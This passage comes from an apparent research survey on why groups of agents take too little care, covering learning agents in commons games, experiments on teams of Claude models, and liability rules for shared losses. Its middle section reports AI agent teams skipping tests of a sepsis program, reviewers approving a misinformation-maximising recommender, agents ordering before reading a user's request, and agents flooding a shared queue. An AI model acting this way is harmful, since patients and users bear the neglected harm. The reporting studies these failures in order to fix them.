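Care can fail in this way when lapses are dangerous. In the one-round example with a 20% risk per lapse and a check that costs 10, the tipping point was about 37% carelessness. Untrained learners are careless 50% of the time, so a check saves the learner who makes it an expected 7.7, less than it costs. The learners therefore check less often, which makes checking worth even less, and they end up in the careless equilibrium. They would probably have become careful if they had started out checking 80% of the time.

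When lapses are much less dangerous, other agents' behaviour matters less, because two lapses rarely cause accidents in the same step. In the two-state example with a 1% risk, a check still saves about 0.36 when all ten agents act at random, more than its cost of 0.3. The main obstacle to learning to check in that case is that accidents are rare.

Learners can deal with relative overgeneralisation by judging each action by the best result it has ever given, but this makes the problem of rare accidents worse. In the climb game, both players will then choose A, because its best result is 11. Palmer and colleagues note that such optimism fails when rewards are random. In a variant of the game, both players choosing B yields either 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but an optimistic learner prefers B because its best result is 14. In the database example, this rule would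 make every agent careless, since the best result of a lapse is that nothing goes wrong and the agent saves the effort of checking.

Hysteretic Q-learning is a milder form of optimism that uses a lower learning rate for disappointing results than for good ones. Suppose these rates are 0.01 and 0.1 in the 1% example. If the learner still values the next working step at 97, its estimate for lapsing settles at about 97.25, above the 97 for checking. The lower rate discounts bad results that may be a partner's fault, but it also discounts accidents that the learner causes itself.

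Palmer and colleagues tested hysteretic learners in a simulated game where two firefighters have to coordinate to put out a fire. They also tested lenient learners, which ignore many bad results early on and fewer later. Each firefighter made one irrevocable choice that determined the outcome. When the two could see each other choosing, they mostly learned good joint policies. When they chose out of each other's sight, both kinds of learner tended to settle on worse ones. Learners may therefore benefit more from seeing a partner's precaution in time to match it than the pairs of people in Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment did from learning of their partner's choice afterwards.

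### Learners who can cause a collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* studies learners in a stochastic game with a prosperous and a degraded state. Barfuss's textbook sets out a version for two players. In the prosperous state, each player either cooperates, by paying into a shared fund that grows and is then split equally, or defects and pays nothing. The probability of a collapse is

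q_c × (number of defectors / number of players)

In a group of two with q_c at 0.2, the chance of collapse is 10% if one agent defects and 20% if both do. This is the proportional accident function, except that each defector adds only q_c/n to the risk, an amount that shrinks as the group grows. The chance of recovery doesn't depend on what anyone does.

*Multi-stability*, a worked example in code, sets the contribution at 5 and the fund's multiplier at 1.2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator loses 2, so without the threat of collapse this is a prisoner's dilemma. After a collapse, both players get −5 at every step until the environment recovers, with a 1% chance of recovery per step. The equilibria then depend on how much the players value the future.

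| Discount factor | Equilibria | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Mutual defection | Tragedy |
| 0.67 to 0.91 | Mutual defection and mutual cooperation | Coordination |
| Above 0.91 | Mutual cooperation | Comedy |

The 2020 study found these three types when the collapse was severe and distant enough. It also found conditions in which even strong concern for the future does not lead to comedy. The example in pyCRLD's *Ecological Public Good* appears to be such a case. In it, the penalty for collapse is 4 per step instead of 5, and the environment recovers ten times as fast. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a discount factor of about 0.78, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

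According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre, larger groups cooperate only if the collapse is more severe. The 2020 study found that in large groups, the severity per actor needed for cooperation approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on how productive the contributions are.

The study used actor-critic learners, which estimate how good each state is and adjust their action probabilities accordingly. *Multi-stability* shows how such learners behave when both equilibria exist, with γ at 0.75. When one learner starts out cooperating 95% of the time, both end up always cooperating if the other starts above about 16.5%, and always defecting if it starts below that. Two identical learners have to start at about 61% or more to end up cooperating. A pair that began by choosing at random would therefore learn to defect, as in the database example with dangerous lapses.

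Patience makes the good equilibrium much easier to reach. If γ rises from 0.75 to 0.9 with everything else unchanged, the tipping point for identical learners drops from about 61% cooperation to about 4%, so a pair that began at random would learn to cooperate. But learning is slow near a tipping point. In *Multi-stability*, it took about ten times as long as it did from a start close to full cooperation. An observer could therefore watch such a group for a long time without knowing whether it will learn to cooperate.

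These learners have an important advantage over real ones. Barfuss's textbook explains that models of this kind replace the noisy result of each step with its average, as if the learner collected unlimited experience before every change of strategy. A rare collapse therefore affects every update in proportion to its probability. The learners never draw unlucky samples or blame the wrong action for a collapse, so they fail only because of their incentives and starting points. Learners that must sample would probably do worse in the same game when collapses are rare.

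Sampling can also make learners look more cooperative than they turn out to be. In the textbook's example, two learners play a prisoner's dilemma, without any collapse, for 20,000 steps. They start with a bias towards cooperation and cooperate for a while, but later mostly defect. The timing of the switch varies from run to run. A group of learners could therefore do well in a short test shortly before its behaviour deteriorates.

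In *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024) extend the theory to resources that can change abruptly. They predict social tipping points beyond which cooperation sustains itself, even if the actors never interact directly, because their shared environment gives them the incentive to cooperate.

### Over-use and explicit precautions

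Earlier experiments with more complex learners mostly concerned over-use. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), independent deep Q-learners collected apples in a simulated field. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby, and not at all in an area the agents had stripped bare. Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps.

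For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were too unskilled to do much damage, and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became so good at harvesting that they emptied the field partway through each episode. At the low point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when acting at random. Their harvests recovered from about episode 1,500 because they had learned to use the beam on each other, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time and let the apples grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable. A single agent with a field to itself learned to harvest sustainably, so the overharvesting came from sharing the field.

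The experiment shows that learners trained only on their own rewards can ruin something they all depend on, and can get worse with practice. Carelessness differs in its timing, because untrained harvesters are too inefficient to do harm, whereas untrained database agents skip half their checks. With ten agents and a 1% risk per lapse, accidents occur in about 4.9% of working steps before training, compared with 0.5% once the agents have learned to check and lapse only when exploring. The beam also has no close counterpart, since removing a rival leaves more apples for the agent that fires, while removing a careless colleague from the database only lowers everyone's risk.

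In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) studied a simulated water supply with four agents. Each agent opened or closed a valve and earned a reward for the water it delivered, and the episode ended if the supply ran out. They compared fully independent learners with systems that shared information in various ways, and most of the systems were still inefficient at equilibrium. Running out of water is a kind of collapse, but it results directly from how much the agents take.

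*Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent model that does include a separate precaution. In this model, d defectors in a group cause a collective failure with probability 1 − ρ^d, which is the accident function for independent lapses with q = 1 − ρ. Members can defect, contribute, or contribute and also pay an extra cost k for protection. Protection reduces the risk for everyone, but only if at least M members pay for it, where M is two or more.

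An agent gains by paying k only if its payment is sufficiently likely to complete the quorum while the group is in danger. When almost everyone defects, a lone protector can't complete the quorum, so making protection more effective doesn't help it spread. With some settings, the population can end up as all cooperators, all defectors, or a mixture of defectors and protectors, depending on where it starts.

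In Li and colleagues' model, strategies evolve by spreading when they earn more, and agents don't learn from individual accidents. Geng and colleagues recount earlier work showing that, in two-player games, some simple learning rules follow the same kinds of equations as evolution. But those equations average over chance, so they also leave out the effect of rare accidents.

| Environment | The careful choice | How the harm arises | What adapts |
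|---|---|---|---|
| One-player game in Barfuss's textbook | A cautious action that pays less | A risky action may cause a collapse | One learner that samples |
| *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* | Paying into a fund, which also lowers the risk | Defectors raise the chance of collapse | Actor-critic learners |
| Li and colleagues | Paying separately for protection | Defectors raise the chance of failure | Shares of strategies in a population |
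| Perolat and colleagues | Harvesting less | Stripped areas don't regrow | Deep Q-learners that sample |
| Pretorius and colleagues | Closing a valve | The water runs out | Actor-critic learners that sample |

The one-player game has a clear care action and an agent that learns from samples, but no other agents to harm. In the 2020 game, a contribution both lowers the risk and produces a separate benefit, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation is care. The two experiments in which several agents learn from samples include only over-use. None of the five trains several independent learners in a setting where precaution is a separate action and a lapse rarely leads to an accident.

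Such an experiment would need long runs. If a mostly careful agent lapses in 5% of steps and each lapse has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the agent causes about one accident every 2,000 working steps, while an episode in Perolat and colleagues' game lasted only 1,000 steps.

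## Carelessness in teams of language-model agents

A team of language-model agents may take less care than one agent working alone, even though each agent can read about the danger of a lapse in its instructions and its developer has usually trained it to avoid harm. Reinforcement learners, by contrast, learn about the danger by causing accidents.

### One agent against nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared teams with single agents on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models, and all the agents in a given comparison ran on the same model.

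In the first programming task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 sepsis patients, and treating only those 27 would bring spending to $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up.

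The second program recommended 50 news articles. Its goals were to keep misinformation to 5% of the list and to reach five million views, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

In the single-agent version, one coder did the whole job. In the team version, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared files but could not message each other. This table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below the single agents', in percentage points. The score is either the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

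| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

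In the consulting tasks, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote business proposals, and another model scored their ethics from 1 to 7. Some clients wanted help with activities such as predatory lending or evading sanctions. Teams running on Opus 4.1 scored clearly below the single agent. Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower when the prompts put business first, and the gaps for the other models were smaller.

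These scores are an imperfect measure of care, because a program that treats every patient catches every sepsis case even if nobody has checked the program. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also examined what the agents did while they worked.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People often do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, a term John Darley and Bibb Latané used in a 1968 study of bystanders at emergencies. Srinivasan and colleagues looked for it in the agents by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of every run. Claude recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data and whether any had noticed harm, such as sepsis patients going untreated. When an agent had noticed harm, Claude also recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, left it to someone else or argued that it didn't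 need fixing.

Teams tested the assembled program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent in the team noticed harm in 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of recommender runs. Testing is a best-shot task, meaning that one agent's test is enough for the whole team, so nine agents should have been more likely than one to get it done. If the nine agents noticed harm independently, the 27% rate would mean that each noticed it in only about 3% of sepsis runs. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrates, so whole teams may have skipped the test together.

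On average, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of this gap the recorded behaviour could explain. The gap fell to 18 points when they accounted for testing, to 17 when they added noticing harm, and to 4 when they added attempts to fix it. Together, the three accounted for 84% of the gap. Adding attempts to fix harm produced the largest drop, but an agent that never tests the program will rarely find anything to fix, so the regression can't show how much each step contributed.

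It also doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the gap. The researchers controlled which runs used a team, but not who tested or fixed anything. Sonnet 4.6 knew each run's final result when it labelled the transcripts, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the recommender task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12-point gap, and this share was not quite statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation of the sepsis results but a weak one of the recommender results.

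### Changes to the team

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams as safe as single agents. In one version, the manager named one of the eight coders safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and gave every coder a copy. The table shows average gains in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of the sepsis gain that testing, noticing and fixing accounted for.

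| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender | Sepsis gain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 | 4 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 | 2 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15 | 5 | 6% |
| Lead and specification together | 32 | 9 | 62% |

The lead and the specification seem to work in different ways. Naming a lead restored testing and fixing. The specification left the rates of testing and discovery unchanged, and the researchers infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules. Using both was most reliable. It brought teams into the single agents' range on the sepsis task. On the recommender, it brought teams to within a few points of the single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points short. In the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead alone raised the team above the single agent, and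 adding a specification raised it further.

Group chat raised the sepsis score by 54 points for Mythos Preview but lowered it by 3 for Opus 4.6. Review did not reliably help either, whether the coders reviewed each other or the manager or separate reviewers did it, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, saw a likely reason in earlier versions of these tasks. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, so they caught little. One agent wrote a balanced recommender itself but still approved a colleague's strategy for maximising misinformation.

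Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system also failed to close the sepsis gap. Like the safety lead, these coders had instructions to fix any problem they found in any module. The main difference was that only the lead had the job. This fits the best-shot model, in which naming one agent works better than asking everybody. Naming one also settles which of several identical agents should act. Even an arbitrary difference between agents can help them work this out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine running on some models completed more jobs when each agent's prompt contained a different number.

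### One agent per user

The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on one shared resource. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served every user, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The results below are for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings, where team members could message each other.

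| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

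The fourth setting involved group food orders and travel bookings, in which one user had a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many agents in the computing-budget setting did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, which again suggests that no agent had been taking responsibility for the whole budget.

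In the group orders, agents did something close to skipping a check. The agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message had entered its context. The harm then fell on another agent's user. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failures and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they changed nothing. Allowing only a lead agent to check out gave 47%. This didn't help because the problem was the timing of messages, and a lead could just as easily order before a message entered its context.

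Besides serving everyone, the coordinator had the advantage of having all the users' requests in one place. Missing information did cause some failures in the clinic, especially with Sonnet 5. But when patients' details arrived over several calls, 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed had an agent who eventually held all the relevant facts and still didn't book them properly. Three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. They told agents to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information that came through other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call.

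### Shared resources that can collapse

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier test, a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, and the stock collapses if it drops below 5 tons. Two other versions apply the same rules to a pasture and a polluted river. The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. Letting the agents talk reduced over-use by 21%.

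Newer models do better when resources are plentiful. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them on a fishery in which agents that catch too little drop out permanently. Averaged across the models, the fishery lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs when the lake could easily support all five agents, but in only 20% when the lake's capacity shrank. The first figure is higher than GPT-4o's rate in 2024, although GPT-4o also had to manage the pasture and the river, which models found harder.

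Rehm also let the agents write and vote on their own laws. In the plentiful lake, the share of runs in which no agent starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the poorest lake, the share rose only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed laws that would remove a member to save the rest, then voted those laws down.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that more reasoning ability does not reliably produce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes one such experiment, in which reasoning models free-rode more than other models and avoided paying to punish free-riders. Anthropic saw an extreme case of overuse when agents flooded a shared job queue with automatic requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

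### Are the agents free-riding?

In the one-round model, an agent free-rides when the burden of a check exceeds its own share of the harm prevented. Either quantity is hard to find in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams. The experiment did not reward coders for finishing early or penalize them when the program missed a sepsis patient. Testing the whole program would have taken a coder a few more steps, but the experiment did not penalize extra steps. The results therefore show that teams took less care, but not that any agent gained by it.

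A model that was rewarded in training for completing assigned tasks, and penalized for going beyond its instructions, might be reluctant to make wider checks. Models may also have learned from human writing to leave problems to others. Training makes some difference, since Shen and colleagues found large gaps with Opus 4.1 that nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not in the recommender task.

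A simpler explanation may be that coders skipped the test because their prompts and roles didn't assign it to them. Shen and colleagues observed that coders tended to ignore a constraint when a manager left it out of their instructions. But the coders can't simply have lacked information about the safety goal, because they all had a specification of what the whole system had to achieve and still didn't test it more often.

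*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models disregarded the group's results even when helping had no downside for them and their instructions told them to cooperate. Tiny incentives improved the behaviour of models that understood the task but wouldn't help, while explicit protocols improved the behaviour of models that struggled to carry it out. The reason for failing to cooperate may therefore differ from model to model.

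The researchers could separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of having colleagues by giving one coder all eight sets of the manager's module instructions to complete one after another. If this coder also failed to test the assembled program, the instructions would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the presence of colleagues would matter.

In a second experiment, researchers could deduct checks and accidents from a budget that the tested agent needs for its own work. The experiment could use the earlier one-round example with ten agents, where a check is worth 20 to an agent if the others are all careful and 2.7 if they are all careless. Researchers would script the other nine agents and tell the tested agent how they behave. The three explanations predict different results for this experiment.

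| Change | Agent that weighs its own costs | Agent that relies on others | Agent that does only its assigned job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check costs 25 instead of nothing, and the others are careful | Stops checking | Skips the check at both prices | Skips the check at both prices |
| A check costs 10, and the others are careless instead of careful | Stops checking | Starts checking | Still skips the check |
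| A check is free, the others are careful, and the prompt assigns the check to this agent | Was already checking | Starts checking | Starts checking |

The free check is the most informative case. If an agent skips it despite understanding that an accident would drain its own budget, the cost of care is not the reason. To measure the effect of training, researchers could repeat the experiment with two versions of one model, one rewarded for staying within its assigned task and the other for the result of the whole project. They would also need to vary the wording of the prompts, because a difference that appears under only one wording may have little to do with incentives or training.

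## Liability rules when one lapse can harm everyone

Liability law is meant to correct the negligence externality by making those who cause harm pay for it. It can impose an outcome-based charge, which an agent owes after an accident even if it was careful, or a conduct-based charge, which only careless agents owe. When many agents share one system, the two charges can lead to very different behaviour.

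### Strict liability and negligence

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand ruled on a badly secured barge that had drifted from its pier and damaged other boats. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

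B < P × L

Here the loss includes everyone's, so for the shared database it is nL.

A negligence rule turns this test into a standard of due care, and those who cause harm pay for it only if they fell short of that standard. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were.

With one injurer, strict liability and negligence can both produce the right amount of care. If a precaution costs 10 and prevents an expected harm of 40, the injurer takes it under either rule. If it costs 60, the injurer skips it under either rule, but pays for the resulting harm only under strict liability, since the victims bear it under negligence.

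Under a negligence rule, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how far to drive (Shavell 1980, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*). Under strict liability, they do. But if the law compensates careful pedestrians for every injury, pedestrians have no reason to limit how far they walk. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives.

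The same problem arises with the database. Suppose twenty companies use it, an accident costs them 2,000 in total, and a checked command still has a one in 1,000 chance of causing one. Each command then carries an expected harm of 2, of which only 0.1 falls on the company that runs it. Under negligence, a company that always checks will run a command that earns it 1, although the group loses 1. Strict liability would stop the company from running that command, but the other companies, sure of compensation, would have less reason to rely less on the database.

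### Charging twenty agents

Each of the twenty agents loses 100 if the data is destroyed. A check costs an agent 10 and removes a 20% chance that its own command destroys the data. Per round, the group loses 200 if every agent checks and an expected 1,977 if none does. Without liability, both outcomes are equilibria.

Now suppose that after every accident each agent bears the whole loss of 2,000, made up of its own 100 and a charge of 1,900. If k of the others are careless, a check saves an agent

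0.2 × 0.8^k × 2,000

A check reduces an agent's expected charge by 400 when the other nineteen agents are careful, but by only 5.76 when they are all careless. Since a check costs 10, universal carelessness is still an equilibrium. The charge is large, but a lone check only lowers the chance of paying it from 98.8% to 98.6%.

The same kind of charge would remove the bad equilibrium with up to sixteen agents. To remove it with twenty, each agent would have to bear about 3,470 after an accident, and with forty, about 300,000. The charge of 1,900 still helps because it makes universal carelessness harder to reach. Without it, checking stops being worthwhile once an agent expects each of the others to lapse more than 18% of the time, and the charge raises that threshold to 88%.

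A conduct-based charge can remove the bad equilibrium at any group size. Suppose that only the careless agents share the 2,000, so each of m careless agents bears 2,000/m, and that careful agents get full compensation for their own loss of 100. A careful agent's total cost is then 10, whatever the others do. The table shows how much an agent saves on average by checking, before subtracting the cost of the check.

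| Careless agents among the other nineteen | No charge | Everyone bears 2,000 | Only the careless share 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 131 | 246 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 43 | 166 |
| 19 | 0.29 | 5.76 | 98.8 |

Every figure in the last column is far above 10, so care is always the best reply.

When all twenty agents are careless, no money changes hands under this rule, because each agent's share of the 2,000 equals its own loss of 100. But an agent that starts checking passes its loss to the other nineteen, so universal carelessness is not an equilibrium. This result depends on compensating careful agents. If they had to bear their own losses, an agent that checked alone would expect to lose 108.6, against 98.8 if it lapsed too.

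Liability can lead every agent to take care even when the damages are split unequally. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, give an example in which two injurers can prevent a harm of 100 by spending 20 each. If both are negligent, A pays 90% of the damages and B pays 10%. A would rather spend 20 than pay 90, so A takes care. B would then owe the whole 100 if negligent, so B also takes care.

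### Observing conduct and setting the standard

An outcome-based charge requires only proof of the accident and an estimate of the loss, while a conduct-based charge also requires reliable logs of each agent's checks and a standard for what counts as careful.

The Hand formula can give the wrong answer here if a court takes the other agents' behaviour as given. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, explain that courts usually ask whether the defendant failed to take one more precaution that would have been worth its cost. If all twenty database agents were careless, one more check would have saved the group only 5.76 and cost 10. Every agent could therefore show that its own check wasn't worth making, and the court would find nobody negligent. To avoid this, the court should ask what the check would have been worth if all the other agents had made theirs,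 which is 400.

Custom could mislead a court in the same way. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger has found that when people judging negligence know what is customary, they rely on it more than on whether a precaution was worth its cost. If no company performs a check, skipping it may look reasonable even when the check is worth its cost.

A standard can also be too low. Suppose a quick check costs 2, cuts the danger of a command from 20% to 5%, and counts as due care. A full check costs 8 more but saves the agent at most another 5, so every agent makes only the quick check. All twenty agents then meet the legal standard, yet their expected loss is 1,283 per round, which full checks would have prevented for an extra 160 in total. An agent that bore the whole loss would save up to 100 by making the full check, so a charge based on outcomes could support full care without anyone having to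 define it.

Varian compared the two approaches for a pair of agents who can choose any amount of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, strict liability works if the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply has to compensate the other for its loss. The other agent, certain of compensation, does nothing, but the best outcome requires no effort from it. In a weakest-link system both agents have to work, so strict liability fails because a fully compensated agent has no reason to make an effort.

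A negligence rule solves this problem. In the earlier weakest-link example, a large and a small company did best together at 89% reliability, but the small one would not choose to go above 80%. The rule sets due care at the effort that gives 89% and makes a company that falls short pay for both companies' losses. If the large company meets this standard, each extra unit of effort up to the standard costs the small company 20 and saves it at least 120, so the small company meets it too. The same reasoning applies to the large company.

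Varian credits this result to a 1973 paper by John Brown. Varian notes that worse equilibria can remain, but expects the legal standard to act as a focal point, an obvious choice that each agent can expect the other to make. Compensation must not exceed the loss, or agents might want accidents to happen.

### Penalties for the whole team

When no one can see who was careless, payments can depend only on outcomes. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free-riding in teams creates a need for an outsider to run incentive schemes that do not balance the budget, under which the members can together receive less than the team produces.

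The database example shows why this may be necessary. Suppose a check costs 25, and the agents agree to divide the loss from any accident in fixed shares. If the others are all careful, a lapse adds an expected 400 to the total loss, so an agent will check only if its share is at least 6.25%. Twenty such shares would add up to 125% of the loss, so no division can keep all twenty agents careful. But if every agent also pays 100 to an outsider after an accident, a lapse costs it an expected 40, and universal care becomes an equilibrium.

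Fixed shares can work when a check costs 10, because each agent then needs a share of only 2.5%. They never work in Holmstrom's model, where agents can reduce their effort by any small amount. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) sets out the proof. At the efficient effort level, an agent who slacks just enough to lower output by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort. To deter this, the agent's pay must fall by at least about ε. Nobody knows who slacked, so the pay of all n agents must fall by that much, for a total of nε. But if the agents always share the whole output, their total pay falls by only ε.

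Border's notes also give a scheme that avoids the problem. If output reaches the efficient level, each member receives a fixed amount larger than the cost of their effort. Otherwise, they receive nothing. No member gains by slacking when all the others work. But if the others aren't working and one member can't reach the target alone, that member has no reason to work either. Like the charge of 1,900 on each database agent, the scheme can therefore leave a bad equilibrium in place.

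Team penalties have other drawbacks. Whoever collects the penalties profits from accidents, so the collector should not be anyone able to cause one. Careful agents also pay heavy penalties for accidents that nobody could have prevented, such as a disk failure, which matters more if they dislike risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally produce efficient effort from risk-averse agents. He proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a bad result while keeping the budget balanced. This contract can produce efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other balanced-budget contract.

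More information about the result can make an outsider unnecessary. *Joint Production in Teams* considers a team of n members whose output has several measurable dimensions. It finds that an efficient scheme that balances the budget and limits each member's liability generally exists if and only if the number of dimensions exceeds the members' total number of choices divided by n − 1. With twenty members who each choose one level of effort, that ratio is 20/19, so two dimensions are enough. An operator might therefore do better to collect more detail about accidents than to raise the penalties for them.

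### Losses along a chain

When agents work in sequence, investigators can often tell where a failure began even if they can't tell how careful anyone was. In *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024) study how to use this information. In their model, each agent in a chain invests in its own reliability, and nobody can observe the investments. If one agent fails, all later agents fail too, and each failure adds to the total loss, which the agents must cover between them.

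The obvious rule makes the first agent to fail pay for everything. But some of the later losses might have happened anyway. For efficient investment, that agent should pay

ℓ_i + Σ (p_(i+1) × … × p_k) ℓ_k

Here ℓ_i is the loss from agent i's own failure, the sum covers all later agents k, and each p is the probability that an agent succeeds when it invests efficiently and receives what it needs from the agents before it.

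Suppose one program prepares a file and another uses it to update a database. If the first fails, the failure itself causes a loss of 100 and the missed update causes another 900. The second program would have completed the update 90% of the time. The first program's operator should pay 100 + 0.9 × 900, or 910, and the second program's operator should pay the remaining 90, even though the second program did nothing wrong this time.

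Making the first agent to fail pay everything can be wasteful. Gudmundsson and colleagues construct a chain of agents in which almost all of the potential loss, about 1, is at the end. Each agent invests nearly 1 to avoid having to pay, so twenty agents spend nearly 20 to protect something worth 1. Investing almost nothing would be better. The rule also gives later agents a reason to want earlier ones to fail, because the later agents would then owe nothing. Gudmundsson and colleagues identify one efficient rule under which no agent wants any other to invest more or less than the efficient amount.

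These rules balance the budget, and they are efficient despite Holmstrom's result because they depend on which agent failed first as well as on the size of the loss. But whoever sets the payments has to know every potential loss and how investment affects each agent's reliability. For new AI systems, few operators could estimate either with confidence.

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) considers what agents do once a disruption has begun. A firm that can't meet all its contracts has to cancel one, the firm affected must then cancel one of its own, and so on until the disruption reaches a final customer. If each firm pays only for the loss it causes directly, it may choose a cancellation that costs its neighbour 1 but sets off a long series of further losses, even when it could have ended the disruption at a cost of slightly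 more than 1.

One proposed solution is to have each firm pay a fixed share of the total loss, regardless of which contracts the firms cancel. Every firm that has a choice then wants to minimize the total. One suggestion is to set each firm's share according to how many of the possible routes through the network include it. Firms that the disruption never reaches would still pay.

Fixed shares work here because choosing the less harmful cancellation costs a firm nothing extra. They would not make the twenty database agents more careful, because those agents have to pay for their checks and an equal share of the 2,000 loss is 100, which each agent already loses.

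### Dividing responsibility between careless agents

Suppose two agents each run an unchecked command at the same moment, and either command alone would have destroyed the database. Courts often use a but-for test, under which a defendant caused a harm only if it would not have happened without the defendant's action. Under this test neither agent caused the loss, because the other's command would have destroyed the data anyway. Yet the data would have survived if both agents had been careful.

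The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test avoids this result. Under this test, an agent is responsible if it belongs to some group whose actions were enough to cause the harm, but would not have been enough without that agent. A's command was enough by itself, so A passes the test as a group of one, and so does B. Both are responsible, but the test doesn't determine how much each should pay.

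The Shapley value is one way to divide the loss. Each agent's share depends on how much their lapse raises the probability of the accident when the lapses are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Here whichever lapse comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each agent comes first in half the orders, so each is assigned half the loss.

If B's command had only a 50% chance of destroying the data, the shares would be unequal:

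| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
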